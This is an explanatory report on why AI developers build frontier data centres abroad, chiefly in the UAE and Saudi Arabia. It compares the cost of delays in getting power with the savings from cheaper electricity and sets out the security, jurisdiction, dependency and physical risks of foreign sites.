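# Building frontier AI data centres abroad for power, and the security risks

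## What frontier AI data centres are and why their location matters

A frontier AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of specialised computers used to develop and run frontier models. These are the most capable general AI models of the day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Most of the largest sites are in the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters. Developers and their partners are now building or planning very large sites in other countries too, including Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi and the data centres of Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company.

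In this report, the home state is the country where the AI developer has its headquarters, and the host state is the country where the data centre is. The United States is both for a site in Texas that serves OpenAI, but if the site is in Abu Dhabi, the host state is the United Arab Emirates, whose courts, police and intelligence services can also reach the machines.

### Training, research and answering customers

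A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Training finds good values for the weights. Computers feed data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeat. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent frontier training run at about 100 septillion calculations, or 1 followed by 26 zeros. If every person on Earth did one calculation per second, this would take about 400 million years. Developers finish in a reasonable time by using hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work.

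Training a model produces a set of computer files called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training or paying for it. That makes the weights the most valuable thing in the data centre that a thief could steal over a network.

The final training run uses only a small part of the computing capacity, or compute, that goes into a model. In Ostrovsky's figures for three developers, OpenAI and the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs used less than a quarter of research and development compute. The rest went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. Some of this research compute goes to inference, which means running a model to get answers from it. For instance, researchers have a model attempt thousands of problems, then grade the attempts and train on the good ones.

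Inference for customers is the same operation. When a person or program sends a request, the data centre performs on the order of 100 trillion calculations to produce a reply.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how compute divides between these uses. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) collects conflicting estimates. The International Energy Agency wrote in 2026 that AI's energy use had shifted decisively from training to inference, and the consultancy McKinsey expected inference to overtake training in 2027. The Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI found the trend unclear, because higher customer demand may also push developers to train larger models.

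Distance from users matters more for some uses than for others. Training chips must be close to one another because they constantly exchange results, but they can be far from users because the weights come out long after the data goes in. Research inference can also be done far away because no customers are waiting for it. Only inference for customers gains from being near its users, which Brookings says improves performance and lowers bandwidth costs. Soliman (2026) argues in *AI, the Gulf, and the US* that this favours the Gulf states, because their position between Europe, Asia and Africa shortens the path that data must travel.

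For written text, though, the gain is small, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* shows. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, so it takes 12.5 milliseconds to cover the 2,500 km from Texas to New York and about 50 milliseconds to cover the 10,000 km to Tokyo. A model that writes 100 words per second takes about 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word reply. Even if an AI agent exchanged 200 messages, one after another, with a data centre 10,000 km away, the distance would add only about 20 seconds. Distance matters more for self-driving vehicles and AI-driven video games, where a fraction of a second counts. Some customers also want their data processed in their own country for legal or political reasons. But for chatbots and coding agents, nearness to users is a weak reason to build a gigawatt data centre in one country rather than another.

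### Megawatts, gigawatts and chips

The industry measures these sites by the electric power they can draw. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

A 1 GW data centre can run roughly 200,000 to 250,000 GPUs of the Vera Rubin generation, which the chip designer NVIDIA began shipping in 2026. *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports an estimate by Young Liu, the chairman of the server maker Foxconn, that a site of this size would hold about 3,557 racks. NVIDIA puts 72 GPUs in each rack, which gives roughly 256,000 GPUs. A Japanese project that NVIDIA (2026) announced in July has 27,500 GPUs of the same generation in 140 MW, or about 196,000 per gigawatt.

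Part of the gap may arise because some figures cover only the IT load, which is the power that the computers draw, while others include cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI, which tracks 99 large AI data centres through satellite images and permits, estimates that cooling and losses add 20 to 50% to the IT load. OpenAI's site at Abilene in Texas, for example, has an IT load of 824 MW but a total capacity of about 1.2 GW. News reports often give one number without specifying whether it is the IT load or the total capacity.

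Foxconn estimates that the site would cost up to $47 billion, including about $32 billion for racks at $9.1 million each. In a year, electricity would cost $1.3 billion and the hardware would lose about six times that much in value. A developer whose chips sit idle for lack of electricity therefore loses far more than it would by paying a higher electricity price. This is why developers care so much about time to power, the time from deciding on a site to having electricity for it.

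Sites of this size are new. The record size for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In late 2026 the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with an estimated IT load of 1,246 MW. Epoch AI's figures are outside estimates, and it expects about one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

Few countries could generate enough power for the whole AI industry. Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of US power generation, but half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Smaller countries can compete to host one or two gigawatt-scale sites, which need far less power.

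### Who owns, who operates and whose models run

Several parties may own or operate parts of a large AI data centre. One owns the land and buildings, another may own the chips, a third may operate the site, and a fourth may own the models.

At Abilene, OpenAI owns neither the buildings nor the chips that run its models, which shows that these roles can be split between companies even within one country. The first two buildings are on Lancium's campus. Crusoe (2024) announced that funds under the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure sponsor the buildings, while Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, designs, builds and operates them. A single tenant took all of the space on a long lease. Crusoe did not name the tenant, but earlier reports cited by Data Center Dynamics identified it as the cloud company Oracle. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists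 Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

Cloud partners own virtually all the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI mostly use their parent companies' machines. Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres, where the developer may not control the computers at all.

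The division of roles matters more once a site is abroad. A host-state company might own only the land and buildings, while an American cloud company owns the chips and employs everyone who handles them. Or the host-state company might own the chips too and rent them out. News reports would describe both as an American AI data centre in a foreign country, but the two arrangements give the host state very different access to what is inside. Brookings therefore expects the severity of the risks to depend on whether an American or a foreign cloud company operates the site, what work the site does, and how closely the host state's aims match those of the United States.

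### Four kinds of risk

An August 2026 paper from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is the first in a project on the security of such sites. It sorts the risks into four groups.

The first risk is theft and sabotage. A frontier site holds chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights, which foreign intelligence services, insiders or other groups may try to steal. They may also damage the site, or gain hidden access and use it to watch or manipulate the AI systems that run there. Domestic sites face these risks too. Epoch AI points out that a gigawatt site anywhere needs thousands of construction workers from many firms, whom nobody can vet completely, and that its cooling equipment is visible from space. Anyone arguing against a foreign site therefore has to show what risk the location adds.

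The second group of risks comes from foreign jurisdiction. A data centre is subject to the law of the country it is in, which may allow the government to compel a company to disclose data or change how it runs the site. Brookings extends this concern to close allies, because their legal and intelligence systems are independent and do not always serve American interests.

The third is long-term dependency. If a large part of the American AI industry relied on sites in a few host states, those states could use that reliance as leverage in a dispute, and the developers could not easily move. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but calls the comparison imperfect and doubts that AI data centres will ever become so concentrated. Soliman, who writes for the Middle East Institute, describes the same leverage from the hosts' side. Gulf governments expect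 their income and influence from oil to shrink, and a large part of why they want to host data centres is the hope that supplying both energy and compute will keep them important.

It is unclear how hard it would be for a developer to leave a foreign site. By Foxconn's figures, the racks lose their value in about four years, so a developer could let the site age and put its next chips elsewhere. But it would still need a gigawatt of electricity for them, and if that had been easy to find elsewhere, it might not have gone abroad.

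The last group of risks is physical vulnerability, which Brookings separates from dependency because it does not work through political pressure. During the 2026 war with Iran, drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Even a friendly host government that promises not to interfere cannot promise that nobody will attack. Reinforced buildings and air defences help, but they add cost and may still fail against repeated swarms of cheap drones.

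Brookings considers the useful question to be which assets and workloads may go to which countries, and under what conditions. It does not conclude that frontier data centres must stay at home. The paper gives no probabilities and does not rank countries; it leaves that to further papers over the following nine months. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funds the project. Google develops frontier models and builds data centres around the world, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, although Brookings states that its publications represent only their authors' views. The four groups also concern the security of the home state and its industry. The paper does not address the separate problem of whether a developer's duties under safety rules at home still apply abroad.

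Sorting data centres by workload is sensible, and Brookings regards sites that develop new models, through training or research inference, as the most sensitive. But sorting them is harder than it looks, because even a site that only serves customers must hold the weights of the models it runs. Keeping training at home therefore does not keep those weights out of foreign sites that serve the models. It does keep unfinished models, training data and research code at home, and it means that losing a foreign site would interrupt a service without halting development of the next model.

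A data centre's workload can change. NVIDIA designs its Vera Rubin racks for both training and inference, and one site can run many jobs at once for different users. A site that began by running models for customers could later use the same chips for training, and outsiders often cannot tell who is using a data centre, let alone for what. A government that allowed inference abroad but not training would need some way to check what the chips were doing.

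## How a shortage of power at home sends data centres abroad

To open a gigawatt site in the United States, a developer and its partners need electricity, the equipment to deliver it, permission to build, and money. A problem with any of these can delay the whole project. RAND (2025), a US research organisation, warned that American companies would find moving abroad more appealing if they could not get reliable and affordable power at home. However, some causes of delay would affect a project in any country, while others exist only in particular American counties.

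### From a plot of land to a powered site

Most data centres get their power from the public grid. Before a utility promises hundreds of megawatts to one customer, it must check whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and it may have to build new ones. New power plants need a similar study before they can connect. In 2024 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported in its series *Compute in America* that nearly 12,000 generation and storage projects were waiting to connect, with more combined capacity than all existing US power plants. Developers typically withdraw over 70% of such projects because the wait is long and the transmission work often costs 50 to 100% as much as the plant itself.

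Where existing lines are full, a project may have to wait for a new one, which takes ten years on average. One line from Kansas to Indiana needed the approval of 1,700 landowners, and many had still not agreed more than a decade after it was first proposed. US utilities have never connected more than 10 GW of new data centre demand in one year, according to *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) from BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm. A host country with spare lines and power plants near a site can offer a connection much sooner, though not every host has them, and Norway has its own grid queue.

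Data centres need enough generation as well as a grid connection. S&P Global estimates that US power plants have about 70 GW to spare in the tightest hours, against about 85 GW of data centre requests by 2030. It expects data centre operators to face much tighter limits than that 15 GW gap suggests. One reason is surely that spare plants in one region cannot help a site in another if the lines between them are full. The Gulf states can add plants quickly. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the Institute for Progress study, told the AI policy publication Transformer in 2024 that the UAE and Saudi Arabia had a record of doing so, thanks to experience, established suppliers, natural resources and lighter permitting.

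Equipment is scarce too. In 2024 US buyers waited one to two years for a large transformer, two to four times as long as in 2019. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. But the shortage is worldwide. A site in Abu Dhabi also needs transformers, and a host state that has to build gas plants for it must order turbines from the same few manufacturers. Going abroad avoids the wait only if the host already has plants running below capacity or early delivery slots with the manufacturers.

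Large energy projects also often need permits from several agencies, whose reviews can take years, according to RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026). In one week of 2024, Transformer reported that regulators had blocked an Amazon deal to expand a data centre with power from a nearby nuclear plant, and that Meta had reportedly abandoned a site after someone found a rare species of bee there. A government that badly wants a data centre can shorten such reviews. These permits concern land, wildlife and power lines, not AI safety rules, which some people see as a separate motive for building abroad.

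Local opposition has grown since then. Residents object to the electricity and water data centres use, the few jobs they bring, and their possible effect on power bills. Brookings reports that some counties already have moratoriums on new data centres and that bipartisan bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing in some states. Some governors have turned to taxes on data centres' energy use. Quartz (2026) reports that Virginia has a new rate class under which large customers must pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity they contract for, even if they use less. A developer that meets a moratorium in one county will normally try another county or state before another country, so local bans push projects abroad only if they become very common.

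The last requirement is capital. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected this to rise by another 75% in 2026. The IEA concludes that companies can no longer fund the construction from their balance sheets alone. Developers therefore need outside investors, and some of the richest are governments that also want to host data centres.

### What a delay costs

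To compare these obstacles with the price of electricity, suppose a developer can choose between a site at home with power at $80 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and a site abroad with power at $40. A 1 GW site running at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year uses 8.76 million MWh. At $40 less per MWh, the foreign site saves about $350 million a year.

The chips and buildings cost far more than the electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. Spread evenly over five years, that is $6 billion a year. If a finished one-gigawatt site goes six months without electricity, the developer and its partners lose about $3 billion, more than the cheaper power would save them in eight years.

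The site uses about 44 million MWh over five years. On the same numbers, if domestic power came six months sooner, the developer could pay $68 per MWh more than abroad for all five years' electricity and still break even.

The result depends only a little on the assumptions. Epoch AI finds that data centres typically draw only 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, which reduces the savings from cheap power. Buildings last longer than five years, so it may be fairer to count only the computing hardware, which is about two-thirds of the cost. Newer hardware is also more expensive. Foxconn estimated up to $47 billion for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin chips.

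| Assumptions for a 1 GW site | Cost of six months' delay | Yearly saving from cheaper power | Years of saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion, full power | $3.0 billion | $350 million | 8.6 |
| $30 billion, 70% of full power | $3.0 billion | $245 million | 12 |
| Computing hardware only ($20 billion), full power | $2.0 billion | $350 million | 5.7 |
| $47 billion, full power | $4.7 billion | $350 million | 13 |

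All four rows assume that the hardware is on site and idle. A developer that expects the delay can order its chips later, but it loses revenue and research time instead. A recent contract gives a rough idea of what these are worth. Anthropic agreed to pay $45 billion over six years for about 460 MW, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (2026). That comes to about $16 billion per gigawatt per year, or $8 billion for six months. Much of this pays for chips, buildings and power, so it is not all profit, but it suggests that $3 billion is a cautious estimate of the cost of delay.

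So speed matters more than price. Taxes and tariffs that make American power more expensive should drive away fewer projects than moratoriums and queues that delay it. On these numbers, a foreign site is the better choice only if it opens sooner. A Gulf campus with very cheap gas is a worse choice than a Texas site that opens six months earlier.

The example also leaves out the risks of the location. A 10% chance of losing a $30 billion site has an expected cost of $3 billion, enough to cancel out the gain from a six-month head start.

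### The power forecasts and how they fared

In 2024 the Institute for Progress estimated that AI data centres worldwide, which then needed around 10 GW of power in total, could need over 130 GW more by 2030. It expected American power generation to grow by only 30 GW. It concluded that unless American generation grew faster, companies would have to build most new AI capacity outside the United States. According to Transformer, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had reportedly already discussed building in the UAE and turned to American sites only after officials in Washington objected.

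The institute compared worldwide demand with US supply, although some of those data centres would have been built abroad anyway to be near their users. The comparison was also very uncertain, as the institute's five methods gave results ranging from 60% to 330% of US generation growth. The headline figure of 130 GW is above the top of that range. At the bottom of the range, the United States could have powered all the world's new AI data centres if nobody else had needed the added electricity.

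RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) gave higher estimates. It found that AI data centres would need 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025, a total of 68 GW by 2027, and 327 GW by 2030 if the supply of AI chips kept growing exponentially. It also estimated that training at a single location could need 1 GW by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, as quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*.

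So far, RAND's near-term forecast looks about right. It implies about 38 GW for 2026, if capacity grew steadily from the 21 GW that ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives for 2025. Epoch AI counted 19.6 GW of total capacity at 96 sites, most of them American, and estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval 30 to 79%). Dividing its count by that share gives a world total of about 43 GW, with a range of 25 to 65 GW. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI measures coverage in computing capacity, and older chips outside its database probably use more power for the same work.

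Single sites have grown faster than RAND expected. Epoch AI estimates that the Amazon site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, had an IT load of about 1,037 MW by November 2026. That is two years ahead of RAND's date for 1 GW at one site, although the site's full power may never have been used for a single training run.

The forecasts for 2030 are harder to judge because they differ widely. The IEA expects all data centres, including those for AI, to use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. If RAND's 327 GW ran at 60 to 80% of capacity, AI alone would use 1,700 to 2,300 TWh, about twice the IEA's figure. At the same rates, the 130 GW from the Institute for Progress would add roughly 700 to 900 TWh, while the IEA expects all data centres together to add 465 TWh.

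The IEA's projection is lower partly because it takes the shortage into account. The IEA has hardly changed it since 2025, despite booming investment, because it thinks bottlenecks in energy equipment and chip manufacturing make faster growth before 2030 less likely. Forecasts of the same market made in the same year differ widely. BloombergNEF raised its forecast of US data centre capacity in 2030 by 52% between December 2025 and July 2026, to 118 GW. Running at 60 to 80% of that capacity, data centres in the United States alone would use 620 to 830 TWh a year.

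RAND found plans for about 300 GW of new US capacity by 2030, but expected a net gain of 82 GW after allowing for failed projects, plant closures and other adjustments, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?*. Of this, 33 GW would be on the grid, close to the 30 GW that the Institute for Progress had forecast. The other 49 GW would be behind-the-meter power, which the institute had recommended as the quickest way to ease the shortage. Data centres will have to share the 82 GW with factories, homes and electric cars.

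BloombergNEF gives the best current estimate of how much capacity the shortage might displace. It calculated how much data-centre capacity the expected sales of AI chips would fill by 2033 if nothing else limited growth, and its figure for the United States was 63 GW more than it thinks the energy supply will allow. Companies could put some of those chips in other countries, but they could also buy fewer, scrap old ones sooner to make room, or add power supply in the United States faster than anyone has before.

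### Why the largest sites are still American

Despite these obstacles, Brookings considers US time to power among the fastest in the world, though it gives no figures for other countries. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, and its projects move faster than those in most other countries. The five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's database are all in the United States. Each will have an IT load of about 1.5 to 2.3 GW and should be complete in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI's American Stargate sites could together exceed 9 GW by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

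Estimates of how long US data centres take to build depend on whether they include the years before construction. Epoch AI found in 2025 that large US sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. BloombergNEF also counts the time developers spend looking for land, power and permits, and estimates a total of 5.3 years for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, and 8.4 years for everyone else. Nearly all of that difference comes from the stage before construction, which takes the four companies 3 years and other developers 5.7. A foreign government that offers a site with power and permits already arranged therefore helps newer companies most, because they take longest to get through the early stages at home.

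Many American developers now avoid the grid queue by generating power on site, usually from natural gas. Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 GW of gas generators in a $3.4 billion deal, or $2 billion per gigawatt, according to a Financial Times report described in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, because machines break down and AI workloads change quickly. At that price, the generators for a 1 GW site would cost $2.6 to 3.4 billion, before fuel and installation. Six months' delay in the example above costs about the same, so a developer that expects to wait years for the grid has good reason to buy them.

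The IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster route for the industry as a whole, because developers all need the same scarce turbines. It found that only about a fifth of the US projects had started clearing land or building. It expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. BloombergNEF counts 124 GW in announcements but found target dates for only 56% of it. If utilities never connect more than 10 GW of data centres a year, developers will need 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 to meet BloombergNEF's forecast.

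RAND estimates that reforms to grid connection, permitting, transmission and backup power could also free 92 to 297 GW by 2030. The largest part, 65 to 130 GW, would come from changing connection rules, for instance to let new plants share connections that existing plants do not fully use. These are estimates of what is possible if officials act quickly in several areas at once, and RAND warns against reading them as precise forecasts.

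Nscale, a London company that builds and rents out AI data centres, is putting its largest site, the Monarch Compute Campus, in Mason County, West Virginia, even though it already has projects in Norway, where hydropower is plentiful. Digi.no reports that it is building there at Narvik and Glomfjord. Anthropic's $45 billion contract with Nscale covers about a third of the 1.35 GW of computing capacity in Monarch's first phase. Because Anthropic is American, Monarch is a domestic site for it, although the landlord is British.

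Monarch, which lies near the Marcellus and Utica gas fields, will have no grid connection. Cleanview's *Monarch Compute Campus* describes an order for 2 GW of gas generators, about one and a half times the planned computing capacity, with batteries to absorb sudden changes in load. The generators can reach full power from zero in about seven seconds. Deliveries were due to run from September 2026 to August 2027. Nscale has spoken of expanding to 8 GW by 2031.

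State law made this easier. A 2025 West Virginia act lets data centres set up their own small grids and stops local governments from using zoning or noise rules against them, according to Schulz in *Mason County Data Center Reportedly Nets Muli-Billion Dollar Client*. Stormwater from the construction site has since flooded a neighbouring development twice, and many homeowners there are leaving. In October 2026, a state senator next door in Virginia proposed a three-year moratorium on data centres, Data Center Dynamics reported. As long as American states differ this much, a developer can get many of the advantages of a friendlier government without leaving the country.

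Monarch has not opened, so it does not yet prove that the method works. An earlier owner announced the campus in 2023 as a hydrogen project, and it became a gas project only in January 2026. Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the whole first phase in March but withdrew over the summer. Estimates of the opening date have ranged from January 2027 to early 2028. Sævold (2026), in *Aker-selskap bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd*, gives the end of 2027, which would be about two years after the generator order. For now, the case shows only that a company with sites in Norway expects to build quickly enough in West Virginia for a customer in a hurry.

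### The separate pull of sovereign capital

Monarch's larger problem may be money. It has a signed customer, a gas supply and a friendly state government, but it can't be built unless someone pays for the chips. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Nscale lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million, and that the company says no one has yet committed the financing for its Anthropic agreements.

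Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, can fill gaps in funding. Several frontier developers rely on private investors, and Brookings counts the Gulf states' ability to supply capital as an advantage, separate from their cheap energy and permissive rules on where to build. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher who studies semiconductors, told Transformer that there was "a lot of money just waiting there". Gulf governments may accept lower returns or longer waits than a bank would if the investment also brings an industry to their territory.

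But Gulf money can also fund data centres outside the Gulf. MGX, an investment fund in Abu Dhabi, joined a $100 billion alliance that planned data centres in the United States and overseas. A developer could in principle take the money and build in Texas, though it would then have a foreign government's fund as a shareholder. Developers go abroad for capital when the investor requires a local site, or when a host country offers land, power and financing together and no American partner can match the package. Faster grid connections in the United States would do little to make such offers less attractive.

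## The Gulf campuses: what has been announced, built and used

In May 2025 Abu Dhabi offered land, power and financing in one package. During a visit by President Trump, the UAE and US governments unveiled a plan for a 5 GW campus of AI data centres covering 10 square miles (26 square kilometres) of the emirate (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). A week later six companies launched the first project there, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE. It is named after Stargate, the joint venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank build data centres in the United States. Saudi Arabia founded the AI company Humain in the same month. Both countries have announced far more capacity than they have built.

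### Who does what at Stargate UAE

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), the launch statement on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae. NVIDIA supplies GB300-generation chips, and Cisco provides network and security technology. The companies did not say what SoftBank, the sixth partner, would do. G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centres is doing the construction, The National reported in *Stargate UAE progress* (2025).

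It is less clear who will own the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* names G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user, but also mentions reports of export agreements under which G42, Oracle or both could acquire 100,000 of NVIDIA's best chips a year. If G42 does own the chips, a company from the host state will own the buildings and the hardware, and American companies will run the machines.

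Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the landlord, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Hancock reported in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026) that G42's executives have held preliminary talks with US companies about selling a majority stake, which could end his control. A sale might put the chips under American ownership while the land, the power supply and the staff's visas remained under Emirati control.

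Reuters puts the cost of the 1 GW cluster at $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion. Either way, the site costs about as much per gigawatt as an American one, because most of the money goes on the same chips.

The other 4 GW of the campus is much less certain. The UAE was looking for more tenants from the start, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Officials have been revising the plan since the Iranian attacks of 2026 and will probably spread the later data centres across the country, so the 5 GW campus may never be built on a single site.

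### Whether the first 200 MW is running

The partners promised the first 200 MW for 2026. There is no public evidence that it was running in early December. Epoch AI's entry for the site, updated on 23 November, listed an IT load of zero and the status "under construction". Neither G42 nor OpenAI appears to have announced an opening, though both would have good reason to publicise one.

The target for completing Stargate UAE's first phase has slipped within 2026. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund that backs G42, said in December 2025 that the phase would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). More than 5,000 people were then working on the site. By June the forecast was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside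 of US to open in Abu Dhabi this year* (2026). In September G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. In late October it had still given no date more precise than 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

A delay of a few months is small for a project of this size, especially in wartime. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (Al-Eqtisadiah, 2026) cites people familiar with the work who say that state-backed companies kept building the campus throughout the war with Iran, after taking steps to protect their workers.

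Epoch AI projected that the first two buildings, each 100 MW, would be operating on 1 December 2026, but its latest satellite image is from 16 November 2025. In that image, both buildings were partly complete and looked three to six months behind a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate. The Ajman site was more than a year late and due in December 2026. Epoch AI expected the Abu Dhabi buildings to catch up because their construction was moving faster. If they have not caught up, they will open between March and June 2027.

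A finished building also needs chips. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, when the whole UAE had, in Al Mubarak's words, a "couple of thousand". Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW to provide as much compute as 253,000 H100s, an older NVIDIA chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. One GB300 provides about as much as 2.5 H100s, so the two buildings need roughly 100,000 GB300s, about three times what the 2025 permission covered. G42 no longer needs a licence for such purchases, at least until 2027, so export rules probably aren't delaying the opening.

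A foreign site is worth its extra risks only if it opens sooner, and so far construction in Abu Dhabi is not unusually fast. Land clearing began on 9 June 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate for reaching the full 1 GW is January 2028, about 2.6 years later. That estimate assumes eight more buildings, and the 2025 image showed no clear sign that work on any of them had begun. In October 2025, G42 itself expected to need another three years, or about 3.3 years in total. Large American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW.

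Abu Dhabi may have shortened the stage before construction, which takes even the largest American companies about three years. Land clearing began less than a month after the public announcement, but preparation surely started earlier, since Sam Altman was reportedly discussing a UAE site by 2024. Nobody has published how long preparation took. If it took two years or less, the UAE beat the American average, and nearly all of the gain came from the government's ability to assign land and power.

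### Humain's targets, customers and money

Humain's progress is harder to follow because it has several sites. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, set it up and paid for most of its early growth. The oil company Saudi Aramco has since acquired 49%, leaving PIF with 51%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The Saudi state also controls Aramco, so this changes little about who controls Humain.

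Hancock reports that Humain is targeting 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034. Two months later, Arab News put the 2030 figure at 3 GW of data centre capacity. Humain may have raised its target, or 1.9 GW may be the IT load and 3 GW the total. Adding 50% for cooling and losses would bring 1.9 GW to about 2.9 GW.

Both targets are large for Saudi Arabia. All data centres in the kingdom had a combined capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, an increase of about 400 MW in roughly five years. To reach even the lower target, Humain alone would have to add capacity more than four times as fast as the whole country did. Humain says it is on schedule despite the war, but it has not said how many megawatts it operates, so outsiders cannot check this.

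Hancock mentions deals with xAI, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Adobe and Cisco. According to Combs (2026), Saudi Arabia expanded its AI capacity with AMD and Cisco in August 2026, and Amazon was ready to launch a Saudi cloud project by the end of the year.

These partnerships would bring different things into the country. NVIDIA, AMD and Cisco sell Humain equipment that it can rent out, but those deals don't bring it customers. AWS sells computing to businesses of all kinds, much of it unrelated to frontier models. The deal with xAI, now called SpaceXAI, matters most for security because xAI makes frontier models and would bring its own weights. Until the machines are installed, a partnership announcement is weak evidence that any of this will happen.

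The first firm signs of outside demand came on 22 October 2026, when Humain extended its agreement with NVIDIA by up to 84 MW, including 50 MW for an unnamed US customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). If the new capacity uses Vera Rubin chips, 84 MW would power between 16,000 and 22,000 of them. A frontier developer could do useful work with 50 MW, but that is only about 6% of Abilene's IT load.

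On the same day, Humain signed a preliminary agreement with its first customer for a campus at Oxagon, the industrial district of Neom, a new city that Saudi Arabia is building on the Red Sea. Nebius, an AI cloud company from the Netherlands, would take up to 50 MW, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). The campus is under construction, with 360 MW planned and the first part due to open in the last quarter of 2027. Nebius rents computing capacity to other companies, so its customers would decide which models run there, and Humain might not know who they are or what they run.

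Humain will need far more money than it has announced so far. At Epoch AI's estimate for Abu Dhabi, about $38 billion per gigawatt, 1.9 GW would cost $72 billion and 3 GW about $114 billion. Against this, the publicly known sources of new money are:

- about $2.6 billion in contributions for future investments, from the deal between Aramco and PIF
- up to $1.2 billion from the National Infrastructure Fund, a Saudi state lender, under a framework from January 2026 for 250 MW of data centres
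- $2.5 billion that Humain hopes to raise from Saudi and foreign investors.

Together they come to $6.3 billion, enough for about 170 MW at the same price. Humain can borrow against this money and its customer contracts, and some customers may bring their own chips. Even so, the 2030 targets depend on tens of billions of dollars that nobody has publicly committed.

The first loans under the January framework came in November 2026 and totalled $667 million. Humain will spend the money on GPUs, substations and grid connections. If it spent the full amount on racks at Foxconn's prices, it would get about 21 MW of computers. Substations and power lines cost much less per megawatt and last for decades, so it makes sense to build them first and larger than the initial chips require. A Saudi site with a gigawatt connection may therefore hold only a few megawatts of working computers for some years.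 News reports that describe such a site by its grid connection will greatly overstate its computing capacity.

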